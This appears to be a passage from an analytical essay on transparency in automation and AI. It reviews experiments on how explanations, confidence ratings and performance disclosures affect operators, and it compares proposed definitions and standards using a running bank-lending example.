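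Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had information about both routes. This time, access to RoboLeader's reasoning made little difference overall, presumably because people could compare the routes themselves. The value of showing an agent's reasoning therefore depends partly on what else the operator knows. People who described themselves as less prone to complacency coped well with the extra information, while those who described themselves as more prone tended to do worse.

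### Agreeing more often without catching more mistakes

An operator can make better decisions overall without getting any better at spotting a system's errors, as an experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles, with advice from a program that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, they saw how the program weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw its calculations, including which conditions were included and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

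The fuller display made people more likely to accept correct advice, with a large effect size of 0.34. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. But they were no more likely to reject incorrect advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a loan officer receives 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. Without an explanation, the officer accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones:

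correct decisions = 0.80 × 75 + 0.60 × 25 = 75

With an explanation, the officer accepts 88% of the right ones and still rejects 60% of the wrong ones:

correct decisions = 0.88 × 75 + 0.60 × 25 = 81

The explanation has helped, but ten applicants still receive a wrong decision because the officer followed bad advice. If the bank employs officers mainly to catch the model's mistakes, the explanation has not helped them do that.

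The students had the information they needed to do better. When the Recommender overlooked a condition such as rain, the symbol for that condition appeared on the map but not in the Recommender's graph. To notice this, the students had to compare the graph with the map in every mission. The 2024 study also cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which fuller displays led people to reject less of the incorrect advice and made them worse at telling it from correct advice.

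Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar weakness with machine-learning models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). In experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants could see the model's weights and others could not. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

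This study is one of the few that directly test transparency in the sense of a model that a person can follow. It supports the claim that people understand such models better, but it also shows that a loan officer who can work through the lending formula may be less likely to notice that an applicant's income looks wrong.

Some evidence suggests that disclosure can help. In one experiment, Pharmer and colleagues had 72 students steer a ship to avoid collisions, using advice from a program called Caskade, which gave the right direction in 28 of 32 turns. They told the students that the program took navigation rules, safety and efficiency into account. The students followed its incorrect advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in an earlier study without this explanation. They followed its correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, compared with 48% in the earlier study, although turning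 left broke a rule they had learned.

Designers would hope for this pattern, but the explanation was not the only difference between the studies. The earlier version of Caskade did not take the navigation rules into account, so people may have responded to better advice, to the explanation, or to both. Only an experiment that gave two groups the same program, but showed the explanation to only one, could separate these effects.

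### Experiments with nuclear operators and navigators

Most participants in this research are students, who may have less reason than professionals to study a display. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. Two of their three experiments involved automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the third involved automation of entire procedures.

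For individual components, the results favoured disclosure. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the new displays as showing automatic activity beside the equipment it affected, with separate screens for details of controllers and programs. Crews responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations from normal operation, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. In one of these experiments, operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages covered both what had failed and why, but messages about what the automation was doing did not have this effect alone.

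The experiment with whole procedures had a different result. An automatic system started up the plant from cold while the crew supervised it and intervened after interruptions. Some crews had to infer what the system was doing from plant measurements. Others also had displays showing its current step, alerts, past activity and remaining actions. The displays did not clearly improve awareness, workload or achievement of goals, and crews that had them noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant's condition less often.

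One explanation is that the crews read the automatic system's account of its work instead of checking the plant. Similarly, a loan officer who reads in a language-model agent's log that the agent has verified the applicant's income may not open the payslip. But the experiment does not establish this explanation. The component displays put much of the information next to the relevant equipment, whereas the start-up displays were separate, so the position of the displays may have mattered more than the kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle of transparency to automation that acts as an agent.

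Professional navigators benefited from seeing an autonomous system's reasoning. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 navigators 16 traffic situations in which the system planned how to avoid collisions and shallow water (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 2024). They tested four versions of the display, which disclosed different amounts about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. Fuller displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Heavy traffic generally made the system harder to understand, but with the fuller displays it did not reduce the navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning.

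Despite this benefit, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display included its reasoning. That delay could be dangerous if a collision were seconds away, though a loan officer can usually spare the extra time.

The design process for the navigators' display may also have helped. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that includes the experiment, describes observations and interviews with 11 navigators to find out what information they needed, followed by design workshops with five. Few organisations do this before adding an explanation to a screen. The result is therefore better evidence for disclosing carefully chosen information than for disclosure in general.

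### Showing people how often a system is right

Almost all these experiments disclosed what a system was doing or how it reached its conclusions. A few told people how likely each piece of advice was to be right, which is closer to disclosing the system's performance.

The experiment with the Recommender showed about half its participants whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The experimenters explained that these labels meant 90% and 60%, which were the rates at which the program was right. People accepted more advice when confidence was high and rejected more when it was low. But this meant they rejected more correct advice as well as more incorrect advice, and overall they did no better than people without the labels. The labels also didn't help people make better use of the program's calculations.

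The reason may lie in the numbers. Even when the Recommender was only somewhat confident, its advice was still more likely to be right than wrong. Assuming equal numbers of each label and no independent checking, the two obvious strategies give these results:

accept everything: (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75% correct

reject the less confident advice: (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65% correct

The labels could improve decisions only if they led people to check the right cases more carefully and find the errors in them.

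McGuirl and Sarter obtained a better result with pilots who had to deal with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the system was in each case were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. In that experiment, the system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. If both levels were equally common and rejecting wrong advice always led to the right choice, the same calculation would give:

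accept everything: (89% + 25%) / 2 = 57% correct

reject the less confident advice: (89% + 75%) / 2 = 82% correct

Here the information changes what the pilot should do. However, rejecting all low-confidence advice is a crude strategy, because pilots who did so also rejected the quarter of it that was right.

Pharmer and colleagues tested confidence ratings in another experiment with Caskade. Half of the 56 students saw a rating between 65% and 80% beside each recommendation to turn. Those students followed the advice 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the others, not a significant difference. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over some effect by about three to one. The ships also passed each other at similar distances in both groups.

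These ratings were less informative than Caskade's actual record. On the easiest problems, it gave ratings of 75% to 80% but was always right. On the hardest, it gave 65% to 69% and was right 59% of the time. Students who took the ratings literally would have seen little difference between advice they could safely accept and advice they should check. The experiment shows that displaying a percentage may achieve nothing, but it is weak evidence against disclosing accurate performance figures.

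The calculation also suggests that the bank should expect a record of performance to help when it could change the decision. An officer who knew that only 300 of the 1,000 past borrowers with scores near 0.50 had defaulted would have a reason to approve the loan. If 450 had defaulted, the score would still have overstated the risk, but the risk would have been above the bank's limit, so the decision would be the same.

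Knowing a system's reliability may also affect how people use an explanation of its workings. The 2024 study of the Recommender describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told people how reliable the automation was before each block of decisions. More detailed displays helped people reject bad advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. People may have seen little point in inspecting the reasoning of a system they expected to be right. Since the system's actual reliability changed along with what people were told, they may also have become more careful after seeing its mistakes.

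### What the reviews combine

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues began with 1,714 articles and ended with 17 experiments, which shows how little of the writing about transparency tests its effects on operators. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and their results ranged from improvement to no effect. Only two found that disclosure increased workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider the overall trend promising when people respond to an agent's proposals, or supervise it and can intervene. They found less evidence that disclosure helps people who only monitor the agent.

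The evidence has several weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The measures also differ. In one experiment, participants with more information did better on questions about the situation, but their ratings of their own awareness did not change. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of the SAT model, found the evidence inconsistent, and asked for a baseline condition in which people receive no such information.

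A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues had more favourable results. According to Pharmer and colleagues' summary, transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount, and increased situation awareness. It also made people more dependent on the automation, which is good if the automation is usually better than the person, as it was in most of these experiments, but harmful if it isn't.

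It is hard to know what produced the improvement, because Sargent and colleagues counted several kinds of information as transparency, including the raw data behind a recommendation, ratings of the system's confidence and instructions about its algorithm. If showing a system's reasoning raised accuracy by six percentage points in five experiments, and showing confidence ratings had no effect in five others, the average improvement would be three points, which matches neither result. Adding more experiments on reasoning would raise the average, even though neither kind of display had become more useful.

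The table sorts the main experiments by the disclosures they varied.

| Experiment | What differed between the conditions | Disclosure | What the design can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic mule | The main motivator, then predictions, then uncertainty | Inner workings | The extra effect of each addition, but not its effect alone |
| Mercado and colleagues | Reasoning, then projections together with uncertainty | Inner workings | The effect of reasoning, but not of projections or uncertainty alone |
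| RoboLeader | The reason for the advice, then the age of the information | Inner workings | The effect of giving a reason |
| Nuclear start-up | The agent's current step, history, alerts and remaining actions | Goals and inner workings | Only the effect of the whole set of displays |
| Navigators | Decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs | Goals and inner workings | The time needed to take in the reasoning |
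| Recommender | Calculations and, separately, confidence labels | Inner workings and performance | The effect of each, and whether they interact |
| Caskade ratings | Confidence ratings | Performance, though the ratings were inaccurate | The effect of those ratings |

Projections and uncertainty estimates appear under inner workings because participants were given no record of how accurate those estimates and projections had been. By this classification, most of the evidence for transparency supports showing people a system's reasoning. There is less evidence about disclosing performance, and most of it comes from confidence labels, not records of past results.

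None of these experiments tested the effect of disclosing goals alone. In studies based on the SAT model, even the simplest display includes the system's goals or plans, so every participant sees them, and the studies cannot show what happens when people misunderstand a system's purpose.

The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed all used cumulative designs, in which each display keeps the previous information and adds more. If operators do best with the fullest display, the last addition may have helped by itself, or it may have made sense only because of the earlier information. The order also matters, because if information about the system's performance always comes last, people may already have made up their minds from the information about its reasoning.

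Loose terms also cause a problem when companies and lawmakers use the results. The displays in these experiments generally matched the simulated agents' actual reasoning, because the experimenters had written both. The results therefore don't support a bank's use of importance scores that may be unfaithful. The participants were also operators or people playing that role, so the results provide little evidence about whether a letter would help a refused applicant find a mistake.

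### An experiment that could tell the disclosures apart

A factorial experiment varies several things independently and tests every combination. Daronnat and colleagues (2022) moved towards this design in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, which examined both the level and the type of an agent's visual explanations. Descriptive explanations had a more positive effect than prescriptive ones. The same approach would work for disclosures about goals, inner workings and performance.

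With each disclosure either present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 displays. Suppose the bank assigned loan officers to them at random. Every officer would see the same applications and the same recommendations from the lending model. One group would see nothing else, which would provide the baseline that Skraaning and colleagues wanted. The others would see one, two or all three of these:

- Goals: a statement that the score predicts whether a payment will be 90 days late, and takes no account of the size of the loan.
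- Inner workings: the formula, with the amount that each of the applicant's details adds to the score.
- Performance: the number of past borrowers with similar scores who defaulted.

The applications should include both problems that a particular disclosure would help officers solve and ordinary cases where the recommendation is right. Without the ordinary cases, an officer who overrode every recommendation would appear to be an expert.

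| Problem in the application | What the officer should do | Disclosure that should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model approves a very large loan, although the officer's instructions are to limit losses | Realise that the score ignores the amount, and refer the loan for review | Goals |
| The file shows that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake | Repeat the calculation without it | Inner workings |
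| The score falls in a range where the model overstates the risk | Approve the loan despite the recommendation | Performance |

The bank would mainly measure how often officers decide correctly, with separate figures for cases where the model's recommendation is right and cases where it is wrong. It could also test officers' understanding by asking them to predict the model's output for new applicants, and record how long each decision takes. Trust ratings would be worth collecting only alongside these measures.

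The effect of disclosing goals would then be:

average score of the four groups shown the goals − average score of the four groups not shown them

The other two disclosures appear equally often on both sides, so they cannot explain the difference. The bank can also compare the same officers to test the effects of disclosing inner workings and performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 350 officers, or 44 in each group. That is twice as many people as in the largest experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, but the bank would be testing all three disclosures at once.

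Testing whether the disclosures work better together requires a larger experiment. For example, the bank might want to know whether a record of performance helps more when officers can also see the formula. This means comparing two differences, and detecting a gap of the same size between them would take about four times as many people, or roughly 1,400. Few banks can spare that many loan officers, so several might have to run the experiment together.

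The earlier studies suggest some precautions. Each officer should see only one of the eight displays, because an officer who has read a system's goal can't be expected to forget it. Officers should not find out after each case whether the model was right. Participants in the Recommender experiment received this feedback, so even those without confidence labels could learn how reliable the program was. The displays should be similar in length, with neutral text in place of missing information, because extra reading can increase workload.

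Finally, the bank should test at least two versions of each disclosure, written by different people. If the RoboLeader experiment had included only the ambiguous version of the agent's reasons, it would have appeared to show that an agent's reasoning does not help its operator.

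## Whether to define, divide or replace the word

The experiment on loan officers could separate the effects of goals, inner workings and performance only because its design specified each one. Contracts are often less specific. Suppose the bank buys its lending software from a company under a contract with the clause "the system shall be transparent". The company could deliver a formula that anyone can follow, a manual for the loan officers, a public report, or software so smooth that the officers never notice it, and could defend any of these as meeting the contract.

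Skraaning and colleagues expect such misunderstandings to hinder safety checks. Designers in one field may not know how people in another use the same terms, so an inspector could test a system for a property its designers never meant it to have. Skraaning and colleagues also expect that getting disciplines to agree on a single classification would be slow and contentious. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed new words, finer divisions and stricter definitions, and each would change the bank's contract differently.

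### Apparency and the translucent box

Skraaning and colleagues prefer "apparency" for the seeing-into sense. They credit the term to Sheridan and Verplank, who wrote a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea machines. The word would remove one ambiguity from a specification, because a designer told to make MCAS apparent to pilots could not comply by hiding it.

The word "apparency" would not tell the designer what to show. Skraaning and colleagues' glass box includes the SAT model, Lyons's model for robots, and AI models that are interpretable by design. The lending formula and a full SAT display would therefore both count as apparent, although the formula does not show the system's goals or performance. If the contract required apparency, the company could comply by handing over the formula, without disclosing that only 300 of 1,000 borrowers with scores near 0.50 had defaulted.

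The translucent box, Skraaning and colleagues' term for partial insight, is even harder to put in a contract, because it does not specify what a supplier would have to disclose. No design method exists for it, so they suggest that designers might learn from relationships such as those between a rider and a horse or a hunter and a dog. A rider cannot explain how a horse's brain works but knows what frightens it. The comparison conveys the aim well, but they do not say how a regulator would verify that a system met it.

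"Translucent" also has an earlier use. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes "social translucence", a term from 2000 for the design of online systems that let group members see one another's actions while keeping some privacy. The bank's software designers might therefore read a clause on translucency as a rule about which colleagues can see an officer's work.

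"Apparency" does not seem to have caught on, even among its supporters. Skraaning and colleagues use "seeing-into transparency" in most of their report. *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020) puts "seeing-into" in brackets, and the group's later article on the 737 MAX went back to "automation transparency". *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether operators should choose how much information they see, also kept the established term. Dropping that term would make researchers' work harder to find, which may explain their reluctance.

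### Dividing transparency by what someone shows

Another remedy is to keep the word and add a qualifier. *Transparency of What?* divides algorithmic transparency into four forms. The table applies them to the lending model and compares them with the three disclosures from human factors.

| Form of transparency | What it covers | Example from the lending model | Corresponding disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
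| Use | The algorithm's goals and uses | The score predicts payments 90 days late, and the bank uses it to decide on personal loans | Goals |
| Data | The sources, processing and quality of the data | Which past loans the company used for training | Mostly outside the three |
| Model | How the model functions | The formula and its weights | Inner workings |
| Decision | The rationale behind a decision | This applicant's missed payment added 0.8 to the score | Inner workings |

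The four forms improve on the three disclosures by including training data, which some outsiders need to know about, and by separating the model from the individual decision. A regulator reviewing the bank's policy wants to know about the model, whereas a refused applicant usually wants to know about one decision. The framework places explainable AI methods under the model and decision forms, which fits the evidence that most such methods disclose inner workings.

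As the abstract defines them, none of the four forms explicitly covers how often an algorithm is right. The bank could put its record of 300 defaults under use, as a warning about relying on certain scores, or under model, as a fact about how well the formula works. But a supplier could provide truthful information under all four headings and still leave out the best reason to approve the applicant's loan. The bank could solve this by adding a fifth heading, for performance, to its contract.

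### Dividing transparency by who receives it

*Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. The most detailed attempt to divide transparency by audience is a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a draft that they helped to write. The IEEE has since ratified it as IEEE 7001-2021 (*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, 2023).

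The drafters doubted that everyone could agree on one definition of transparency, so they wrote one for use within the standard. The standard defines transparency as the transfer of honest information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. The standard treats explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

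The standard covers five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for each, and an assessor decides whether a system demonstrably has the property each level requires. The drafters intended it for software as well as robots, and their examples include loan recommendation systems.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the draft with shortened versions of the levels for robots. For accident investigators, level 2 requires a time-stamped log of the robot's sensor readings, its users' commands and its movements. Level 4 requires a log that also records the robot's high-level decisions and the reasons for them, in a format that follows an existing standard.

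The bank's equivalent of a level 2 log would record each applicant's details and the result. If the software had mistaken a weekly wage for a monthly one, an investigator could find the error by repeating the calculation from the original application. Level 4 is harder to judge when the model is a neural network, because the company might record importance scores as the "reasons". The standard's definition excludes false information, but an assessor who checked only that the log had a column for reasons would miss unfaithful scores.

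The same difficulty affects users. For them, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive guide, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is a function that answers "what would you do if … ?" In 2021, Winfield and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models can now answer both kinds of question fluently, so the harder task is to check that the answers are faithful.

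The levels for users, unlike those for investigators, do not build on one another. A designer may offer the interactive guide instead of the manual. If the bank's contract required only "level 3 for users", the bank might get a system that answers questions but has no manual. The contract would therefore have to list every level the bank wanted.

It is also unclear which of the five audiences the refused applicant belongs to. If the assessor treats the applicant as a user, the system may have to explain its decision. If the applicant counts as a member of the public, level 1 requires only that the system identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) avoids this ambiguity by putting users and affected people in one group and experts in another. But the bank's officer and the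 applicant would then be in the same group, and the bank would have to remember that they need different information.

Loan officers could also miss information about performance, even with a good manual and a system that answers questions. None of the abbreviated levels for users specifically requires disclosure of the system's error rate. The nearest requirement is for safety certifiers, who must see how the maker checked that the system works correctly and suits its purpose.

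### How low the bar for compliance is

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Winfield and colleagues say that merely calling such a system compliant "would be misleading", and that the maker should report its levels for every audience. They expect the right levels to depend on the harm a system could cause.

A bare claim of compliance could conceal who a system is transparent to, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The aircraft's flight recorder logged the sensor readings and the stabiliser's movements, so by the abbreviated levels MCAS would probably have reached level 2 for accident investigators. It would have scored 0 for pilots, because their manual did not mention it, but it would still have met the minimum for compliance.

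A full specification is much more useful. Winfield and colleagues invent a company that plans a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company requires a manual and an interactive guide for users, and a log of high-level decisions for investigators. It leaves out the functions that answer questions because the robot has only a few behaviours and will indicate them with lights and sounds, and it records this reason in the specification. A hospital could challenge the reason before the company built the robot. The bank could ask its supplier for the same kind of statement, and would then know what information was missing before signing the contract.

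### Lists of information and separate terms

Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 12792, a transparency taxonomy for AI systems, in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It lists the separate items an organisation might disclose, called "information elements", and describes what each one means and how it serves different stakeholders' objectives. According to arc42's summary, *ISO/IEC 12792*, the standard helps teams choose among information about the model, the system, and the system's data, lifecycle, governance and context of use. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792* (2025) is the European version.

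The ISO/IEC standard's stated scope is to classify information, not to grade systems, so it could complement the IEEE standard. The bank and its supplier could use the ISO/IEC terms to agree on what each document should contain, then use the IEEE levels to set a minimum for each audience. They would still have to work out which information the loan officer needs by looking at the officer's job.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the vocabulary instead. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means to the user. For the lending model, an explanation would give the weights, and an interpretation would include the fact that 0.50 is the estimated chance of a payment 90 days late.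 NIST puts accuracy under a separate heading, validity and reliability, so a contract that required only transparency, explainability and interpretability would not cover the model's track record.

NIST's terms are clear within its framework but conflict with usage elsewhere. Many machine-learning researchers would not call a network of millions of weights interpretable just because someone explained what its output means. If the bank asked for an "interpretable" model without citing NIST, it would be replacing one ambiguous word with another.

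### Keeping one ideal

Mei and colleagues accept that "transparency" has many uses but propose one ideal for all of them. Information should be user-appropriate, meaning its recipient can understand its content, style and level of detail. It should be user-centred, meaning it gives insight into behaviour the user has seen in their own interactions with the system. It should also be honest, which they define as true, as comprehensive as necessary and free of any intent to deceive.

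Requiring honesty would exclude some disclosures that the other remedies allow. A refusal letter that mentioned only the years in the job, but not the disputed missed payment, would be true but not comprehensive enough. Mei and colleagues apply the same test to importance scores and similar explanations that do not identify causes. They consider these useful to experts but of "dubious honesty" when offered to end-users, because someone could use them to win trust that a system does not deserve.

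The requirement to be user-centred may be too narrow. The applicant has seen only one decision, but the model's overestimate of the risk appears only in the records of 1,000 past borrowers. A bank could cite the definition to argue that those records fall outside the applicant's dealings with the system, and the applicant could cite the same definition to reply that an honest account has to include them.

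An ideal of understandable information also leaves open who has to make the effort. In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues (2023) warn that policies promoting AI literacy may shift the work of scrutiny from organisations to individuals. They treat how an explanation is communicated as a separate part of transparency. They also describe research by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists trusted visual explanations too much and did not notice that models were working incorrectly. Since even professionals can misread these explanations, the bank cannot expect to solve the problem by training applicants.

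Murray-Rust and colleagues propose a more demanding ideal for AI in public services. They call transparency meaningful if someone can technically produce it, it connects to people's lives, and it gives them some way to act. They draw on David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, in which an organisation provides information, and effective transparency, in which its audience can understand and use that information.

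One of their examples is Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, whose design kept workers from sharing information about the people who commissioned the work. Researchers created Turkopticon, a tool that exposed those who treated workers badly. Workers could then communicate and act together to get better jobs, although nobody had disclosed how a model worked or published any code.

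By this standard, a clear and accurate refusal letter is not meaningful if the applicant has no way to correct a mistake or appeal. The test suits a legislator well, because a legislator can create a right of appeal. It suits the bank's contract less well, because the supplier could provide excellent information and still fail if the bank ignored every complaint. The contract would have to require the supplier to provide the information and the bank to review disputed decisions.

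Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, would replace the goal of transparency with "algorithmic justifiability". They argue that people who ask for transparency often want fairness, trustworthiness or a chance to contest a decision, and that justifiability serves these goals better. An algorithm is justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct. The lending formula shows how the score of 0.50 led to a refusal, but given the record of 300 defaults, it does not show that the refusal was right.

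Their proposal treats performance as important, which several other remedies do not. But a good justification need not describe the real cause of a decision. Suppose a bank's network refused an applicant because of their postcode, and the applicant also had debts that would have justified a refusal. An argument based on the debts might show that the decision was correct, but a regulator looking for discrimination would still need to know about the postcode, so the bank would have to both justify the decision and faithfully disclose its cause.

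### What each remedy would change

The remedies are useful in different documents. Designers can use an ideal as a guide even if it is too vague to enforce. The parties to a contract can settle a dispute with a checklist, although it won't show whether anyone benefited.

| Remedy | In a specification | In a research paper | In a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Apparency" | Designers cannot comply by hiding the system | Readers know which of two opposite senses the researchers tested | The supplier still chooses what to show |
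| Use, data, model and decision transparency | Designers plan information under each heading | Readers can tell whether a study explained the model or one decision | The supplier has to cover four subjects, but could omit performance |
| IEEE levels | Designers have a target for each audience | Researchers can compare systems at the same level | The buyer can reject a system that lacks an agreed feature |
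| ISO/IEC information elements | Teams share names for the information they need | Researchers can report exactly what participants saw | The parties can list what the supplier must provide |
| An ideal such as meaningful transparency | Designers have something to test with real users | Researchers can ask whether information led to action | The parties may dispute whether the information was good enough |

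### The case for leaving the word broad

A broad word lets people support a common aim before they have worked out the details. Winfield and colleagues report that transparency appears in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Even Mei and colleagues accept that the word's breadth can help unite researchers from different fields. A broad word also suits legislators, because a general duty to be transparent can outlast the technology it was written for.

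The IEEE standard is a modest example of such cooperation. Its drafters included roboticists, computer scientists, an engineer who studies human-automation interaction and people from industry. They started with a general concern about transparency and ended with different requirements for five audiences. Winfield and colleagues say they sometimes struggled to foresee why an audience would want transparency, and that it was hard to decide what to require without knowing the purpose.

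The 87% is weaker evidence than it looks, because guidelines can all use the same word without agreeing on what it requires. Critics can also reply that a broad word lets a developer meet the easiest sense and take credit for the rest. The bank's supplier might publish its source code, advertise a "transparent" lending system, and leave customers to assume that loan refusals come with reliable explanations.

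A clear case of this would need evidence that a developer met one meaning of "transparency" and led people to believe it had met another. The better-documented cases lack that evidence. For example, Boeing's treatment of MCAS as part of the speed trim system is evidence that a company can gain from a convenient label, but the label was not "transparent".

Privacy notices, which companies use to tell people how they collect and use personal data, come closer. Larsson and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that most consumers do not understand these notices, and other research in which people found the amount of information overwhelming and ignored it. The companies had disclosed the information, but many of the people it was meant for knew no more than before. The studies do not show that the companies intended this result, or that they claimed to have done more than disclose the information.

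Some evidence also suggests that such a claim would work. Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems* describes research in which large amounts of information could make a model seem fairer or more trustworthy, even when the information had nothing to do with fairness. Developers could therefore mislead people with irrelevant disclosures. How often they do so is unknown, so the risk is a good reason to write precise contracts, but not to assume that everyone who uses the broad word is acting in bad faith.

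### Testing whether the remedies work

*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds that two existing frameworks for assessing transparency consist mainly of high-level questions, and calls for measurable criteria and benchmarks. The IEEE levels are meant to be measurable, but the two examples in Winfield and colleagues' paper cannot show that they are, because both products are fictional and each has only one set of ratings.

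A better test would give several independent assessors the same real system and the same documents. Suppose two assessors check a lending system against 100 requirements, and each concludes that it meets 70 of them. They give the same answer on 80. That sounds high, but they would often agree even if they had placed their 70 marks at random:

agreement expected by chance = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

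Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.52, a supplier's result would depend heavily on which assessor it hired. The assessors could discuss the 20 requirements on which they differed, and the standard's drafters could rewrite the ones that were hardest to agree on.

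Agreement among assessors would not be enough, because they could all confirm that a manual exists even if no loan officer can follow it. Researchers would also have to test whether loan officers catch more of a system's mistakes when it has a higher transparency level. If they did not, the levels would reliably measure something that makes little difference to the people using the system.

A cheaper experiment could compare the remedies directly. Researchers could give each pair of buyer and supplier the same description of the lending system and one clause chosen at random. The clause would require the system to be "transparent", to be "apparent", to provide the four forms of transparency, or to meet stated IEEE levels. The buyer and the supplier would then each list what the supplier has to deliver, without talking to each other.

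If the buyer listed ten items and the supplier eight, with five in common, they would have named 13 different items and agreed on 5, or 38%. A remedy that raised this figure substantially would reduce the misunderstandings that Skraaning and colleagues expect. If the pairs given only the word "transparent" agreed as often as those given the remedy, honest buyers and suppliers would have little need for new terms, and the main reason to adopt them would be to stop dishonest suppliers from exploiting the word "transparent".
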